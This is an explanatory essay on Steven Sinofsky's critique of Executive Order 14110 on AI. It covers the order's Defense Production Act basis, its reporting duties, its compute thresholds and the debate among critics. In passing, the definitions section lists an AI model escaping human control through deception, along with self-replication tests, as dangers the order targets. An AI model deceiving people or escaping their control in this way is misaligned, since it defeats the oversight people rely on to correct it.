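# Steven Sinofsky's essay "Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk"

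## The executive order and its critic

Steven Sinofsky, a former president of Microsoft's Windows division, published the essay *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* in his newsletter *Hardcore Software* in early November 2023. In it he criticizes Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial ...", which President Joe Biden had signed on 30 October. The order assigned more than a hundred tasks to federal agencies and required the Commerce Department to make private companies report on the largest AI models they were building. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

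### What a president can do without Congress

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute grants a general power to issue them. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a briefing for Congress's research service, explains that an order has legal force only if the president is using a power that comes from the Constitution or an act of Congress.

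The president can issue an executive order without publishing a draft or inviting public comment. By custom, the White House budget office circulates the text among the agencies it affects, often for three rounds of comments, and Justice Department lawyers check that it is lawful. The statute that governs how agencies make rules does not bind the president directly, but it does bind the agencies, so the public can usually comment when an order leads to a new regulation. The president cannot use an order to spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and an order generally cannot override state law, as the Institute for Law & AI points out. Any later president can cancel it.

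Courts can strike down an executive order. In the leading case, from 1952, President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion became the standard test. It holds that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the act and weakest when he acts against its will, with a "zone of twilight" in between where Congress has been silent. A president who wants to put duties on private companies therefore looks for a statute that authorizes them.

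Biden's lawyers found a legal basis for the order in the Defense Production Act of 1950, which was passed during the Korean War. The GAO, Congress's auditing office, describes three sets of powers in the act. Title I lets the government require manufacturers to fill its orders first, Title III lets it pay companies to expand capacity, and Title VII, among other things, lets it survey industry for weaknesses. Presidents have used the act freely. Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat-packing plants open during the pandemic.

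Biden used only the information-gathering power in Title VII for the AI order, as the legal-affairs outlet Lawfare notes. It lets the president demand reports and records from any person when necessary or appropriate to administer the act, and it expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department reasoned that this power covered AI developers because makers of military vehicles, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI models and would need more powerful ones to keep up with foreign rivals. The department said the government therefore had to know who was building such models, how reliable they were, and whether an enemy could steal or misuse them.

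Some lawyers doubted this from the start. *The AI Executive Order*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster dated 7 November 2023, predicted that attention would turn to whether the president had the authority to compel these disclosures. Mehra (2025) argues in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, that he did not. In Mehra's view, Congress wrote the act to get physical goods made in a crisis, and using it to collect reports about dangers that have not yet appeared stretches it too far.

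The objection is stronger against some of the reports than others. A list of companies and their computing clusters looks like an ordinary industrial survey. Test results on whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon are harder to describe that way, because the government wants protection from the product more than a supply of it. Commerce replied that the defense industry has to prepare for hostile uses too.

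### Two definitions

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages in the Federal Register. It assigns work to over 50 federal bodies, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). Two definitions near the beginning of the order matter for Sinofsky's criticisms.

Biden took the definition of artificial intelligence from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, a law to promote AI research that took effect on 1 January 2021, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. It covers any machine-based system that can pursue human-set objectives by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. It adds that such systems perceive their surroundings, build models from those perceptions by automated analysis, and use the models to work out options. The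 definition is so broad that a bank's credit-scoring program arguably qualifies as easily as a chatbot. No company had to report anything merely because its product met the definition, but the breadth mattered for the agencies, whose instructions mostly referred to "AI" without further limits.

The company reports depended on a narrower term, the dual-use foundation model. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks.) To fit the definition, a model had to:

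- learn from broad data, generally by self-supervision, meaning that it learns from the data itself without human labels;
- have at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, also called weights;
- work across a wide range of contexts;
- perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

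Biden gave three examples of such tasks: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and escaping human control through deception. A model capable of such tasks counted even if its safeguards made it refuse dangerous requests.

### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring two kinds of report. Companies developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or showing an intent to, had to tell the government on a continuing basis about their current and planned training, who owned and held the weights, and how they protected the training and the weights against theft and sabotage. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The National Institute of Standards and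 Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to supply the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

In the other report, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to disclose its existence, location and total computing power.

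The order set size thresholds for models and clusters. It measured models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A compute threshold is the amount of compute at which a legal duty applies.

| What the duty applied to | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Models trained primarily on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
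| Computing clusters | Machines in a single data center, with network links of over 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for training AI |

These numbers applied only "until such technical conditions are defined", and Biden told the commerce secretary to define the conditions and update them regularly. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed keeping the threshold of 10^26 operations for models and raising the network speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits a second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).

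A company that crossed 10^26 operations had to report to the government, but section 4.2 did not cap the size of a model, require a license, or give officials the power to stop a training run. Commerce began with a mandatory survey of known developers on 26 January 2024. Its later proposal would have required quarterly reports, which the government would have treated as confidential.

A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69 million hours, to perform 10^26 operations. A company running 10,000 such chips at once would need about 290 days to reach that total and about seven hours to pass the biological threshold.

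The rate in this example is a fifth of the peak speed that Morrison Foerster quotes from the datasheet for Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. Chips in real training runs fall well short of their advertised peak. Even at the datasheet speed, a cluster needed roughly 50,000 H100s to reach 10^20 operations a second, so the company in the example would have had to report its model but not its cluster.

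In 2023, no known model had reached the threshold of 10^26 operations. Harris and Jaikaran cite researchers who put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, just under it. They also relay an account of a briefing at which an official said that the administration had chosen the threshold to exclude existing models and probably include the next generation. Morrison Foerster estimated that GPT-3, from 2020, had used about 1/318 of the threshold. GPT-3 had still used three times as much compute as the biological threshold, though it was trained on ordinary text.

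Biden also told Commerce to propose rules under a different statute, which covers international economic emergencies. The rules would require American cloud providers to report foreign customers who rented computing power to train large models. This requirement would have applied to companies only after more rulemaking.

### What agencies had to do

Almost everything else in the order was an instruction to the government itself, though some of these instructions could have led to binding rules. Section 4.3, on critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks, directed Homeland Security to write safety guidelines and White House officials to then take steps towards making them mandatory.

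Section 4.4, which Sinofsky cites as section 4.3, dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Homeland Security had 180 days to assess how far AI could help someone produce such weapons, and to send the president recommendations for overseeing the training, release and use of risky models. The Defense Department had to commission a study of biological risks from the National Academies. The White House science office was to draw up a scheme for screening purchases of synthetic DNA, and agencies that fund life-science research would then require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed it. This put pressure on private suppliers through grant money, without imposing a direct legal duty on them.

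Section 4.6 covered open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Biden noted the benefits to innovation and the danger that users would remove the safeguards. He did not restrict the release of these models, but asked for a public consultation and a report with recommendations within 270 days.

Section 5.1 directed the State Department and Homeland Security to speed up visas for people working in AI and other critical technologies, clarify the immigration routes open to experts and startup founders, and consider letting more visa holders renew inside the country. Congress sets the annual limits on skilled-worker visas, so an executive order could not lift them. Section 5.3 directed agencies to promote competition in AI and help small businesses enter the market.

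Sections 7 and 8, on civil rights and consumers, are closer to application-level regulation, which sets rules for particular uses of AI, such as lending or medicine, rather than for building the models. The attorney general had a year to report on AI in sentencing, parole, police surveillance and other parts of criminal justice. The housing department had to explain how existing anti-discrimination law applies to software that screens tenants. The health department had to develop a strategy for regulating the use of AI in drug development and set up a program to track clinical errors involving AI. Independent regulators such as the Federal Communications Commission fell outside the order's definition of an agency, so Biden only "encouraged" them to consider using the powers they had.

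Section 12, the last substantive section, set up a White House AI Council to coordinate all this, chaired by the president's deputy chief of staff for policy. The section listed 28 other posts as members, from the secretary of state to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and let the chair invite other agencies. It gave the council no power to make rules of its own.

### Steven Sinofsky and the week of the order

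Sinofsky joined Microsoft as a programmer in 1989. He later ran development of Office, the company's business software suite, and from 2006 he led Windows engineering. He became president of the Windows division in 2009, oversaw Windows 7 and Windows 8, and left at the end of 2012. The following year he became a board partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm better known as a16z. Board partners sit on the boards of companies the firm has funded but are not full-time investors at the firm. *Hardcore Software* began as a serial memoir of his Microsoft years, and the essay on the order is number 211 in the series.

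Sinofsky knew from experience how a dominant software company operates, and by 2023 he worked with a firm that makes its money from startups, including AI startups. This background is a reason to check his claims about who gains from regulation, but not to dismiss them. He states in the essay that the opinions are his alone and that he is writing as a technologist, not offering legal analysis.

One citation dates the essay to 1 November 2023, but Sinofsky writes only that Biden released the order "this week". Biden signed it on the Monday, and by the end of the week the White House budget office had published a draft policy on the government's own use of AI, according to Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). On Wednesday and Thursday the British government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which Vice President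 Kamala Harris attended for the United States. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

ChatGPT was not yet a year old, and people already disagreed about what to do about AI. Safety advocates wanted governments to oversee advanced AI because they thought it could cause a catastrophe. Accelerationists wanted AI developed as fast as possible and opposed rules that would slow it down. People with different views of the danger also worried about regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules meant to restrain them and end up better protected from competition.

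## Sinofsky's case against the order

In *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, Sinofsky comments on the order roughly in sequence, so his main arguments are scattered through the essay. He makes five independent objections: to using an executive order at all, to acting so early, to the order's definitions and numbers, to its effect on competition, and to treating AI as a special case.

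### The wrong instrument

Sinofsky's first objection is to the kind of document Biden issued. He contrasts it with the work of Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American military research in the Second World War and whose 1945 essay "As We May Think" anticipated personal computing. Instead of one scientist's vision, he sees the requests of many interest groups, fitted around whatever existing law allowed. His argument runs roughly like this:

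1. A president acting alone can use only the powers he already has, so his staff look for what they can regulate instead of working out what they should.
2. They write the text in private. Opponents get no debate beforehand and no record afterwards of who asked for what.
3. Courts will consider whether the president exceeded his authority, but not whether the policy is any good.
4. The next president can cancel the order on his first day, as Trump did with some of Obama's and Biden did with some of Trump's.
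5. People who build new technology need stable conditions.
6. So executive orders are a poor way to govern, and an especially poor way to govern innovation.

He compares the instability to building something amazing at a company whose managers might reorganize the team at any moment.

Biden's use of a Korean War production statute to collect safety-test results illustrates the first premise. Chilson (2024), of the pro-technology Abundance Institute, told the House more bluntly that the order put new burdens on software development that Congress had never authorized.

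Sinofsky uses immigration as an example. He wants more immigrants working in technology and calls section 5 of the order "awesome", but he objects to making immigration easier for one part of the industry when the whole system needs reform. He predicts that companies will word their job openings to fit the loophole and that the largest will do it best. The provision was broader than he suggests, since section 5.1 also covered other critical technologies and startup founders. Only Congress could have passed the general reform he wants, and it had not done so for decades, so rejecting partial measures in the meantime would in practice keep the existing system.

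Sinofsky is partly wrong about accountability. People can challenge the content of a president's order on constitutional grounds, as opponents of Trump's travel ban did by arguing that it discriminated by religion. The public can also usually comment on any regulations that follow. But the Commerce Department sent out its mandatory survey months before it proposed a rule, so the first reports did come before the public debate.

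Sinofsky's warning about reversal proved correct. Trump revoked the order and then told officials to review every action taken under it, according to the Federal Register (2025). A commentator interviewed by the University of Illinois, who thought the order a decent start, had given the same warning. But the warning is in tension with Sinofsky's complaint that the order was premature. If officials are likely to get early rules wrong, it helps that a later president can drop them in a day, since a premature statute might have lasted for decades. When a rule is dropped, a company can stop filing reports, but it can't recover money it spent redesigning products to comply.

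Sinofsky also takes Congress's failure to pass a law as a sign that its members saw no urgency. Elsewhere he complains that Congress has become less effective. If so, its failure to act is weak evidence of what its members thought.

### Too early

Sinofsky had already questioned the precautionary principle in *205. Regulating AI* (May 2023). The principle holds that society should restrict a new technology before anyone has proved it harmful. In the essay on the order, he imagines officials applying it to the technologies that later made ChatGPT possible.

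| Technology | The imagined fear | The imagined rule |
|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | Machines that out-calculate people will destroy jobs or help an enemy | A cap on the chip's speed or on the size of the numbers it can handle |
| The internet | Connected computers will become all-knowing | Caps on the size and speed of data packets and on the number of computers connected |
| Databases | They will store and retrieve more than any human could | Only IBM may build large ones; others must stay small or follow costly rules that IBM helped to write |

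Sinofsky writes that people did voice such fears in books, films and university debates, but that government at the time was optimistic. It funded invention and regulated "problems we knew about", and the technologies flourished. He concludes that government should treat AI the same way.

Sinofsky's argument is most persuasive when he draws on his own career. Microsoft started Trustworthy Computing, its campaign to make its software more secure, when the PC was about 20 years old and engineers had a long list of real failures to work from. He writes that software makers forced to deliver security updates in 1990 would have lacked the connectivity, testing tools and engineering discipline to do it reliably. He puts the AI of 2023 at about the level of the 1990 PC, because it hardly works as intended and the best people in the industry cannot consistently diagnose and repair its faults. He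 admires NIST but thinks it works best when it can base its standards on practical experience. In an interview with AEI, a free-market think tank, Bronwyn Howell makes the point more generally, saying that precaution presumes we know which harms to look for.

This is a serious objection to detailed safety standards, but a much weaker one to a reporting requirement. Biden's order set no caps. The nearest 1970s equivalent of section 4.2 would have been a rule that Intel tell the Commerce Department when it was designing an unusually fast processor, how it guarded the designs, and what its tests had found. Intel might have found this a nuisance, but it would not have made the processor slower. Sinofsky also compares the order to a demand that 1990 software be "bug free", and warns that nobody can cure hallucination, the tendency of AI models to make things up, by decree. The order did not demand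 this. Section 4.1 told NIST to write guidelines that would encourage industry standards. If engineers do not yet understand how AI fails, collecting their test results is one way to learn.

Near the end, Sinofsky writes that "we simply have no in-market products", and therefore no in-market problems. Taken literally, this is false. OpenAI had been selling ChatGPT subscriptions since February 2023. Pixel Envy's *Managing 'A.I.' Risks*, a blogger's reply from the same week, raised this objection. Sinofsky mentions AI products "just in market less than a year" a few lines earlier, and he also discusses hallucinations, schools' troubles with AI, and face recognition, which he calls a decade old. He probably means that no product like ChatGPT had been around long enough for anyone to know its typical failures. That is defensible, and it fits his admission that he does not know whether AI will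 be the next great platform after the smartphone. He says the new products might be an intermediate step, or a part of existing software.

Sinofsky's use of history has bigger problems. His examples include microprocessors, databases and the internet, which we already know turned out well. People also raised alarms about asbestos and leaded gasoline, and they were right. Ian Betteridge, quoted in Pixel Envy's *On Steven Sinofsky's Post on Regulating A.I*, points out that nobody can run an experimental nuclear reactor without a permit. Even computing was more regulated than Sinofsky remembers. For decades the United States restricted exports of computers above set levels of performance, and officials had to keep raising those levels as ordinary machines overtook them. The industry flourished anyway, although the constant revisions support his objection to fixed thresholds.

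Bugs in PC software were mostly small, frequent and fixable, so waiting for them was a reasonable way to learn. But someone who worries that AI will help a terrorist start a pandemic does not expect the first failure to be small. Sinofsky says that people who think they have evidence of such dangers should take it to Congress.

Biden had justified the urgency by the speed of AI's progress. Sinofsky replies that AI was not advancing as fast as microprocessors did under Moore's law, a doubling of the transistors on a chip about every two years. He is wrong by one measure, the compute used to train OpenAI's best model, which grew on the order of a hundredfold between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, while Moore's law would give about threefold. But compute is only an input to a model's capabilities. Sinofsky is more convincing when he adds that nobody had a reliable measure of those capabilities,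 let alone of how fast they were improving.

The essay also gives no way to tell when the early stage is over. In a July 2026 podcast with Theo Jaffee and Sofia Puccini, *AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet*, Sinofsky still argued that governments were rushing to regulate a technology they did not fully understand.

### Definitions and numbers

Sinofsky argues that the order's definition of AI would cover a 1981 spreadsheet that gave buy and sell advice using stock quotes from a Dow Jones service. The first half of the definition does cover it, but the second half, about building models by automated analysis, arguably excludes a spreadsheet whose formulas a person typed in.

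He has a better point about where the definition came from. Congress wrote it for a law that funds AI research, where too broad a definition wastes some money at worst. Biden reused it in an order that told dozens of agencies to look for risks, so its breadth gives officials more to interfere with. Sinofsky goes too far when he writes that the definition will decide whether a future technology exists, because meeting the definition did not by itself require a company to do anything.

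He makes a similar objection to the term "dual-use foundation model". He writes that even poor language models and the internet can already do the dangerous things on Biden's list, so everything that exists fits the definition. He wonders how anyone was ever allowed to publish an encyclopedia. But he concedes that the listed risks, such as help with biological weapons, are "quite worrisome and legitimate concerns of the government". The definition was narrower than he allows, because a model had to perform well at the dangerous tasks. An encyclopedia entry on anthrax does not make it substantially easier for an amateur to build a weapon. It was unclear in 2023 whether a chatbot that answers follow-up questions does, and the companies' test results would have helped to answer that.

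Sinofsky criticizes the order's thresholds most sharply. He asks the reader to imagine regulators in the 1980s who noticed that the biggest spreadsheets had 255 rows and made that the legal maximum, reasoning that humans could not fathom more. But 255 is just the largest number that eight binary digits can hold, and better processors would have made the rule absurd within five years. He writes that every hard-coded limit is a mistake that pushes innovation in some other direction for no good reason.

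Sinofsky quotes both of the order's thresholds but leaves out the words just before them. The Federal Register text shows that those words made the numbers interim, so Commerce could change the 10^26 threshold.

Part of the objection still holds. Officials may leave a default in place for a long time, and Commerce's 2024 proposal did keep 10^26. A more serious problem is that the number of operations measures how much computing a developer used, which is a poor guide to what the model can do. A dangerous model built with more efficient methods can fall below the threshold, while a harmless but wasteful one exceeds it. As chips get cheaper, the threshold also starts to cover ordinary companies. Regular updates deal with cheaper chips fairly well but do much less about efficient methods. The order is less likely than a ban to push innovation in another direction, because a company has far less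 reason to redesign a model just to avoid some paperwork.

### Who gains

Sinofsky's charge of regulatory capture combines a claim about who wrote the order with a claim about whom it helps. He writes that he has "no idea" where the order's numerical thresholds came from, but offers "a good guess" that people who had testified before Congress proposed them, knowing the thresholds would not disturb their own plans. Elsewhere he states as fact that the leading technology companies supplied the input through lobbyists and White House contacts, though he names no company, meeting or document.

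Later evidence fits the guess only in part, and it does not show who chose 10^26. In a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican opponent of the order, cited press reports that staff at RAND, a policy research institute, had given the White House substantial drafts, especially for section 4. A RAND official had testified to the Senate the month before Biden signed the order. RAND does not sell AI, although Cruz notes that its president was also a trustee overseeing the AI company Anthropic. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, both AI companies and academics had favored thresholds of this kind.

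Sinofsky argues that even if the order was not a product of regulatory capture, it was "enormously beneficial to incumbents". He is sure that IBM would have gladly helped the government regulate the personal computer, and he asks what would have happened to electric cars if makers of gasoline cars had written the definition of a car. New software companies already struggle with security audits and medical-privacy rules. He argues that only the largest companies could deal with the 29 senior officials named in the order, or call the White House aide who was to chair the group.

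That misreads section 12. The 29th item on its list is only an open invitation to other agencies, and the council these officials formed had no power to make rules. AI developers were to send their reports to Commerce, so a startup would never have had to deal with 29 departments, though it might well have had to deal with several. In JD Supra's *AI innovation or AI regulation?*, a lawyer warns that six to twelve agencies could issue overlapping guidance, and a small company would find that harder to follow than a large one.

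The main threshold does not fit the theory well either. Only the richest developers could expect to reach it soon, so the duty to report would have fallen on the incumbents first. A company that wanted to burden its smaller rivals would have asked for a lower threshold. The biological threshold is easier to criticize on these grounds, because it was a thousand times lower and within reach of a modest biotechnology company, but Sinofsky does not make that point. He also does not mention the instructions to promote competition in section 5.3, or the pilot program in section 5.2 to give researchers access to computing power and data. The order's help for small companies was limited, though, with one item being up to $2 million in prize money.

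Sinofsky also suspects that the order was meant to force open-source AI developers into court to defend their right to publish. He offers no evidence of that intent, and Section 4.6 of the order asked only for a consultation and a report.

### No special treatment

Sinofsky argues that every use of AI already falls under some regulation. A doctor who makes a bad diagnosis cannot escape liability by blaming the computer, and a landlord who discriminates breaks the law with or without software. He predicts that if the government singles AI out, professionals will have an excuse to avoid it, insurers will raise their rates, and plaintiffs' lawyers will find new people to sue. He also suggests that AI might help reduce discrimination by showing where people have been making unfair decisions.

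He and Biden were closer on this than the essay suggests. Section 7 told the attorney general to support the enforcement of existing civil rights laws, and section 2 stated that using AI "does not excuse organizations from their legal obligations". Sinofsky concedes that section 8, on consumers and patients, is mostly routine government work. He is also not very worried about jobs. He recalls that spreadsheets and word processors were supposed to put bookkeepers and typists out of work, but far more people took up those tasks instead. He predicts much the same for marketers and lawyers who use AI, at least in the near future. Section 6 of the order, on workers, would hardly have prevented this, since it called for reports, guidance and training and did not limit automation.

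Existing law works best when someone can identify the harm, trace it to a person or company, and make them pay. It protects less well against a disaster too large for any company to compensate for, and it depends on the authorities finding out what happened. Sinofsky's example of harmful over-regulation is the self-driving car, which he says is beyond doubt safer than a human driver. About a week before the essay appeared, California had suspended the driverless permits of the company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. State officials said Cruise had at first withheld video of the dragging.

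Sinofsky offers nuclear power and encryption as his own precedents for government getting in the way. He writes that the government chose to fill the country with warheads and allowed few power plants, though the United States had more working reactors in 2023 than any other country. Encryption is the better comparison because, as with the AI order, officials relied on national security powers and set numerical limits on general-purpose software. In the 1990s they treated strong encryption software as a munition and limited the length of the keys in exported products, and protesters printed banned code on T-shirts. Sinofsky thinks secure online shopping might not exist if the government had not backed down.

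Unlike exporters of encryption, who needed permission, AI developers only had to report. But Sinofsky expected officials to flood the White House with proposals to curtail private AI because, he reasons, no agency wants the blame for a terrorist attack. The recommendations that Biden requested in section 4.4 could include regulation, so Sinofsky had good reason to worry about where the reports might lead.

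Sinofsky worries more about the government's use of AI than about companies' use of it. He writes that police might drag innocent people into investigations because a phone or license plate turned up near a crime, and that officials can abuse such data more than any company can. He claims that the order specifically preserves a government monopoly on advanced technology. The order contained no such provision, and it addressed government use of AI more than he acknowledges. The attorney general's report on criminal justice was to recommend limits on how police use AI, though these recommendations would be nonbinding. Section 9 called for a review of the personal data that agencies buy from brokers. Section 10.1 required minimum safeguards, which could include notice and human review, when agencies use AI in ways that affect people's rights, but it exempted national security systems.

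## How accelerationists, safety advocates and other critics responded

Few people answered Sinofsky's essay directly. The technology analyst Ben Thompson endorsed it, the bloggers Nick Heer and Ian Betteridge disputed it, and safety advocates appear not to have replied. Many more people argued about the order itself, often over the same points. Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023) quotes Politico's judgment that the order had immediate support from "both the tech industry and its critics", but that its vast scale suggested an effort to paper over tensions between Washington's rival factions.

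### Thompson and the venture capitalists

Thompson, who writes about the business of technology, quotes the essay at length in Stratechery's *Attenuating Innovation (AI)* and fully endorses its conclusion. He recalls a 2007 interview in which Bill Gates and Steve Jobs were asked what a pocket device would do in five years. Gates offered predictions, while Jobs said he didn't know, because five years earlier he would not have expected maps on a phone. Thompson thinks Biden was behaving like Gates, and that government should act on an invention after it exists, as an editor does with a text. He also writes that companies could exceed the order's "limits" if they were registered and approved, but the order set no limits and required no approval.

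Thompson's most original argument is about AI companies' motives. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Thompson counted 81 signatories from Google, 30 from OpenAI, 15 from Anthropic, seven from Microsoft, two from Meta, both junior, and none from Apple or Amazon. He concludes that the early winners in AI were the most eager to alarm Washington, while Meta, which was giving its models away, did not join them.

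Thompson calls this reading "ultra-cynical", and the numbers don't establish it. OpenAI and Anthropic attracted people who already worried about AI, so many of their employees would have signed regardless of their company's market position. Google had the most signatories, which Thompson explains by saying that it was slow to release products and so caution suited it. The theory is hard to test if both leading and lagging count as motives for alarm. The first two names on the statement were Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and Yoshua Bengio, a university professor.

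Thompson's advice to examine the motives of self-interested people also applies to a16z, Sinofsky's firm. On 3 November the firm published an open letter to Biden about open-source AI, which Sinofsky links to at the top of his essay. a16z's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, signed it, as did Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. The Press Herald also lists Amjad Masad of the coding startup Replit, Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral, and Tobi Lütke of Shopify. McNamara (2023), who also signed the letter, summarizes it in *Open Source AI*. He writes that the order's broad definitions threatened open-source development, that outsiders can find the flaws in open models while those in closed models stay hidden, and that the signatories wanted the administration to keep talking to them.

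The signatories also claimed that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, the difficulty of finding out how a model reaches its answers. Two of them, the a16z partner Martin Casado and the programmer John Carmack, later admitted that this was false. The claim also contradicted Sinofsky's essay, whose case for waiting depends on the premise that even the best engineers could not reliably diagnose what goes wrong inside an AI system.

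Casado told journalists that the reporting requirement would make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. He called most AI engineers a "silent majority" who had been busy building while the largest companies talked to politicians. Suhail Doshi, founder of the startup Playground AI, pledged at least $100,000 towards a lawsuit against any agency that tried to enforce the order. In Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), Horowitz calls parts of the order "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", including its approach to open-source software, though the order asked only for a consultation and a report on that subject. He later asked on a podcast what would happen if curing cancer took 10^26 operations, according to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (2024). The order would have required the developer to file reports but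 would not have stopped the work.

### Models or uses

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI lab, and Jim Fan, a researcher at the chipmaker Nvidia, also criticized the order, but both wanted regulation at the application level. Ng called for laws to make AI applications safe, fair and transparent. He objected to the order's use of a wartime production act. He also objected to the compute threshold, because "today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch" and small companies would eventually have to report too. He expected the reports to become more burdensome, but acknowledged that the order was not yet stifling startups.

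Fan gave an example of what a compute threshold misses. Someone could download a small object-recognition model, train it to classify people by ethnicity, and mount it with a gun on a robot dog. The model would need fewer than 100 million parameters and a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who fears that advanced AI could kill everyone, gave the fullest reply to this view. At the end of the essay, Sinofsky recommends Mowshowitz's section-by-section reading of the order. Mowshowitz argued that once anyone can download a capable model, somebody will remove its safeguards and use it for whatever it can do, even if told not to. In his view, a government that wanted to control how people use AI would have to check the commands they gave to every capable model, which would intrude on far more people than watching a few enormous training runs.

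This argument is strong if a single misuse could be catastrophic. It is weaker if the worst a model can do is help with fraud, because the police can deal with that as they do when criminals use a spreadsheet. Mowshowitz agreed that the models of 2023 did not threaten national security, so he and Ng disagreed mainly about how dangerous AI would become and whether there would be time to write rules once the danger was clear.

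The economist Samuel Hammond defended the threshold as the "light-touch" option. He argued that regulators cannot list a large general-purpose model's dangerous uses in advance because nobody can reliably predict what it will be able to do. A threshold subjects only a handful of models to testing and disclosure.

People on both sides expected the order's compute threshold to become outdated. Ng worried about cheaper chips, while Mowshowitz worried that better algorithms might force officials to lower the threshold. Raising or lowering it would fix one of these problems and worsen the other.

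By 2024 some researchers had given up on computing thresholds altogether. Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab, wrote that the thresholds had "no clear scientific support" as a measure of risk. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told ABC News that people had proposed the measure in good faith but that it was becoming obsolete as developers did more with less computing. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a safety group, accepted that thresholds did not capture exactly what regulators wanted, but he thought this was a poor reason to do nothing.

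### What the reports might lead to

Mowshowitz found that the order was almost entirely requests for government reports, with a mild reporting duty for a few giant companies. He conceded that its definition of AI was bad and hoped officials would fix it. He dismissed the complaint that the order was full of premature regulations, calling it the "Ask Questions First document". He also dismissed the charge of regulatory capture, pointing out that Bindu Reddy, who runs Abacus.AI and attacked the order on many grounds, thought it was, if anything, bad for OpenAI.

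He also expected compliance to be easy. The developer of an obviously safe model could state how much compute it had used, where, and which standard tests it had run. A company that released its weights publicly could answer the question about protecting them by saying they were online. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected more work and warned in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that a developer who crosses the American threshold will "spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies".

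Mowshowitz did share one worry with the order's opponents, that companies required to hand over their safety tests might run fewer of them. He thought the embarrassment of having nothing to report might offset this.

Most of the order's opponents worried more about what would follow the reports. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned of "death by a thousand cuts". He expected agencies to turn voluntary guidelines into back-door regulation, which would be easier while Congress passed no legislation. He later told a House subcommittee that Biden had used a law meant to encourage production to curtail it, and he cited a letter in which twenty state attorneys general made the same complaint to the Commerce Department. Another critic pointed to the boards that approve university research on human subjects, which started out reasonable and only became stricter.

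Mowshowitz agreed that regulation often ratchets up in this way, that it does great harm when it does, and that this was the correct reason to worry about the order. He made an exception for AI because he thought the alternative might be human extinction. He also noted that if the argument applied to every proposal, the government could never even ask a department for a report.

Mowshowitz also wanted the stricter rules that Thierer feared. He hoped the reporting duty would lead to mandatory safety tests, and he favored banning the release of model weights above some level of capability. He wrote that the ability to interfere with AI's capabilities was "the point". So the accelerationists were right that some of the order's supporters saw it as a first step, though this is little evidence of what Biden's own officials intended. One of Mowshowitz's readers argued that the order mattered mainly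 because it brought terms like "model weights" and "compute threshold" into government documents, making later rules much easier to write. If so, the fact that the order only required reports is not very reassuring.

### Critics outside both camps

Nick Heer, who writes the blog Pixel Envy, agreed with Sinofsky and Thompson that an executive order was the wrong instrument and found much of the text messy, but he rejected their conclusion that government should hold off. He accepted that early rules can hamper a new industry, but thought it worse to wait until the companies were rich enough to write the laws themselves. He considered AI a new industry only in a limited sense, since some of the world's most valuable companies were building it. He thought good rules might even help these companies by making people trust their products.

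Heer argues that the risk of regulatory capture is a reason to act sooner. If incumbents gain influence as an industry grows, Sinofsky's advice to wait for real problems makes capture more likely. Heer is less convincing about how to act. He wants a carefully made framework that officials can adjust quickly, but Congress rarely changes laws quickly, while the president can revise an executive order at any time.

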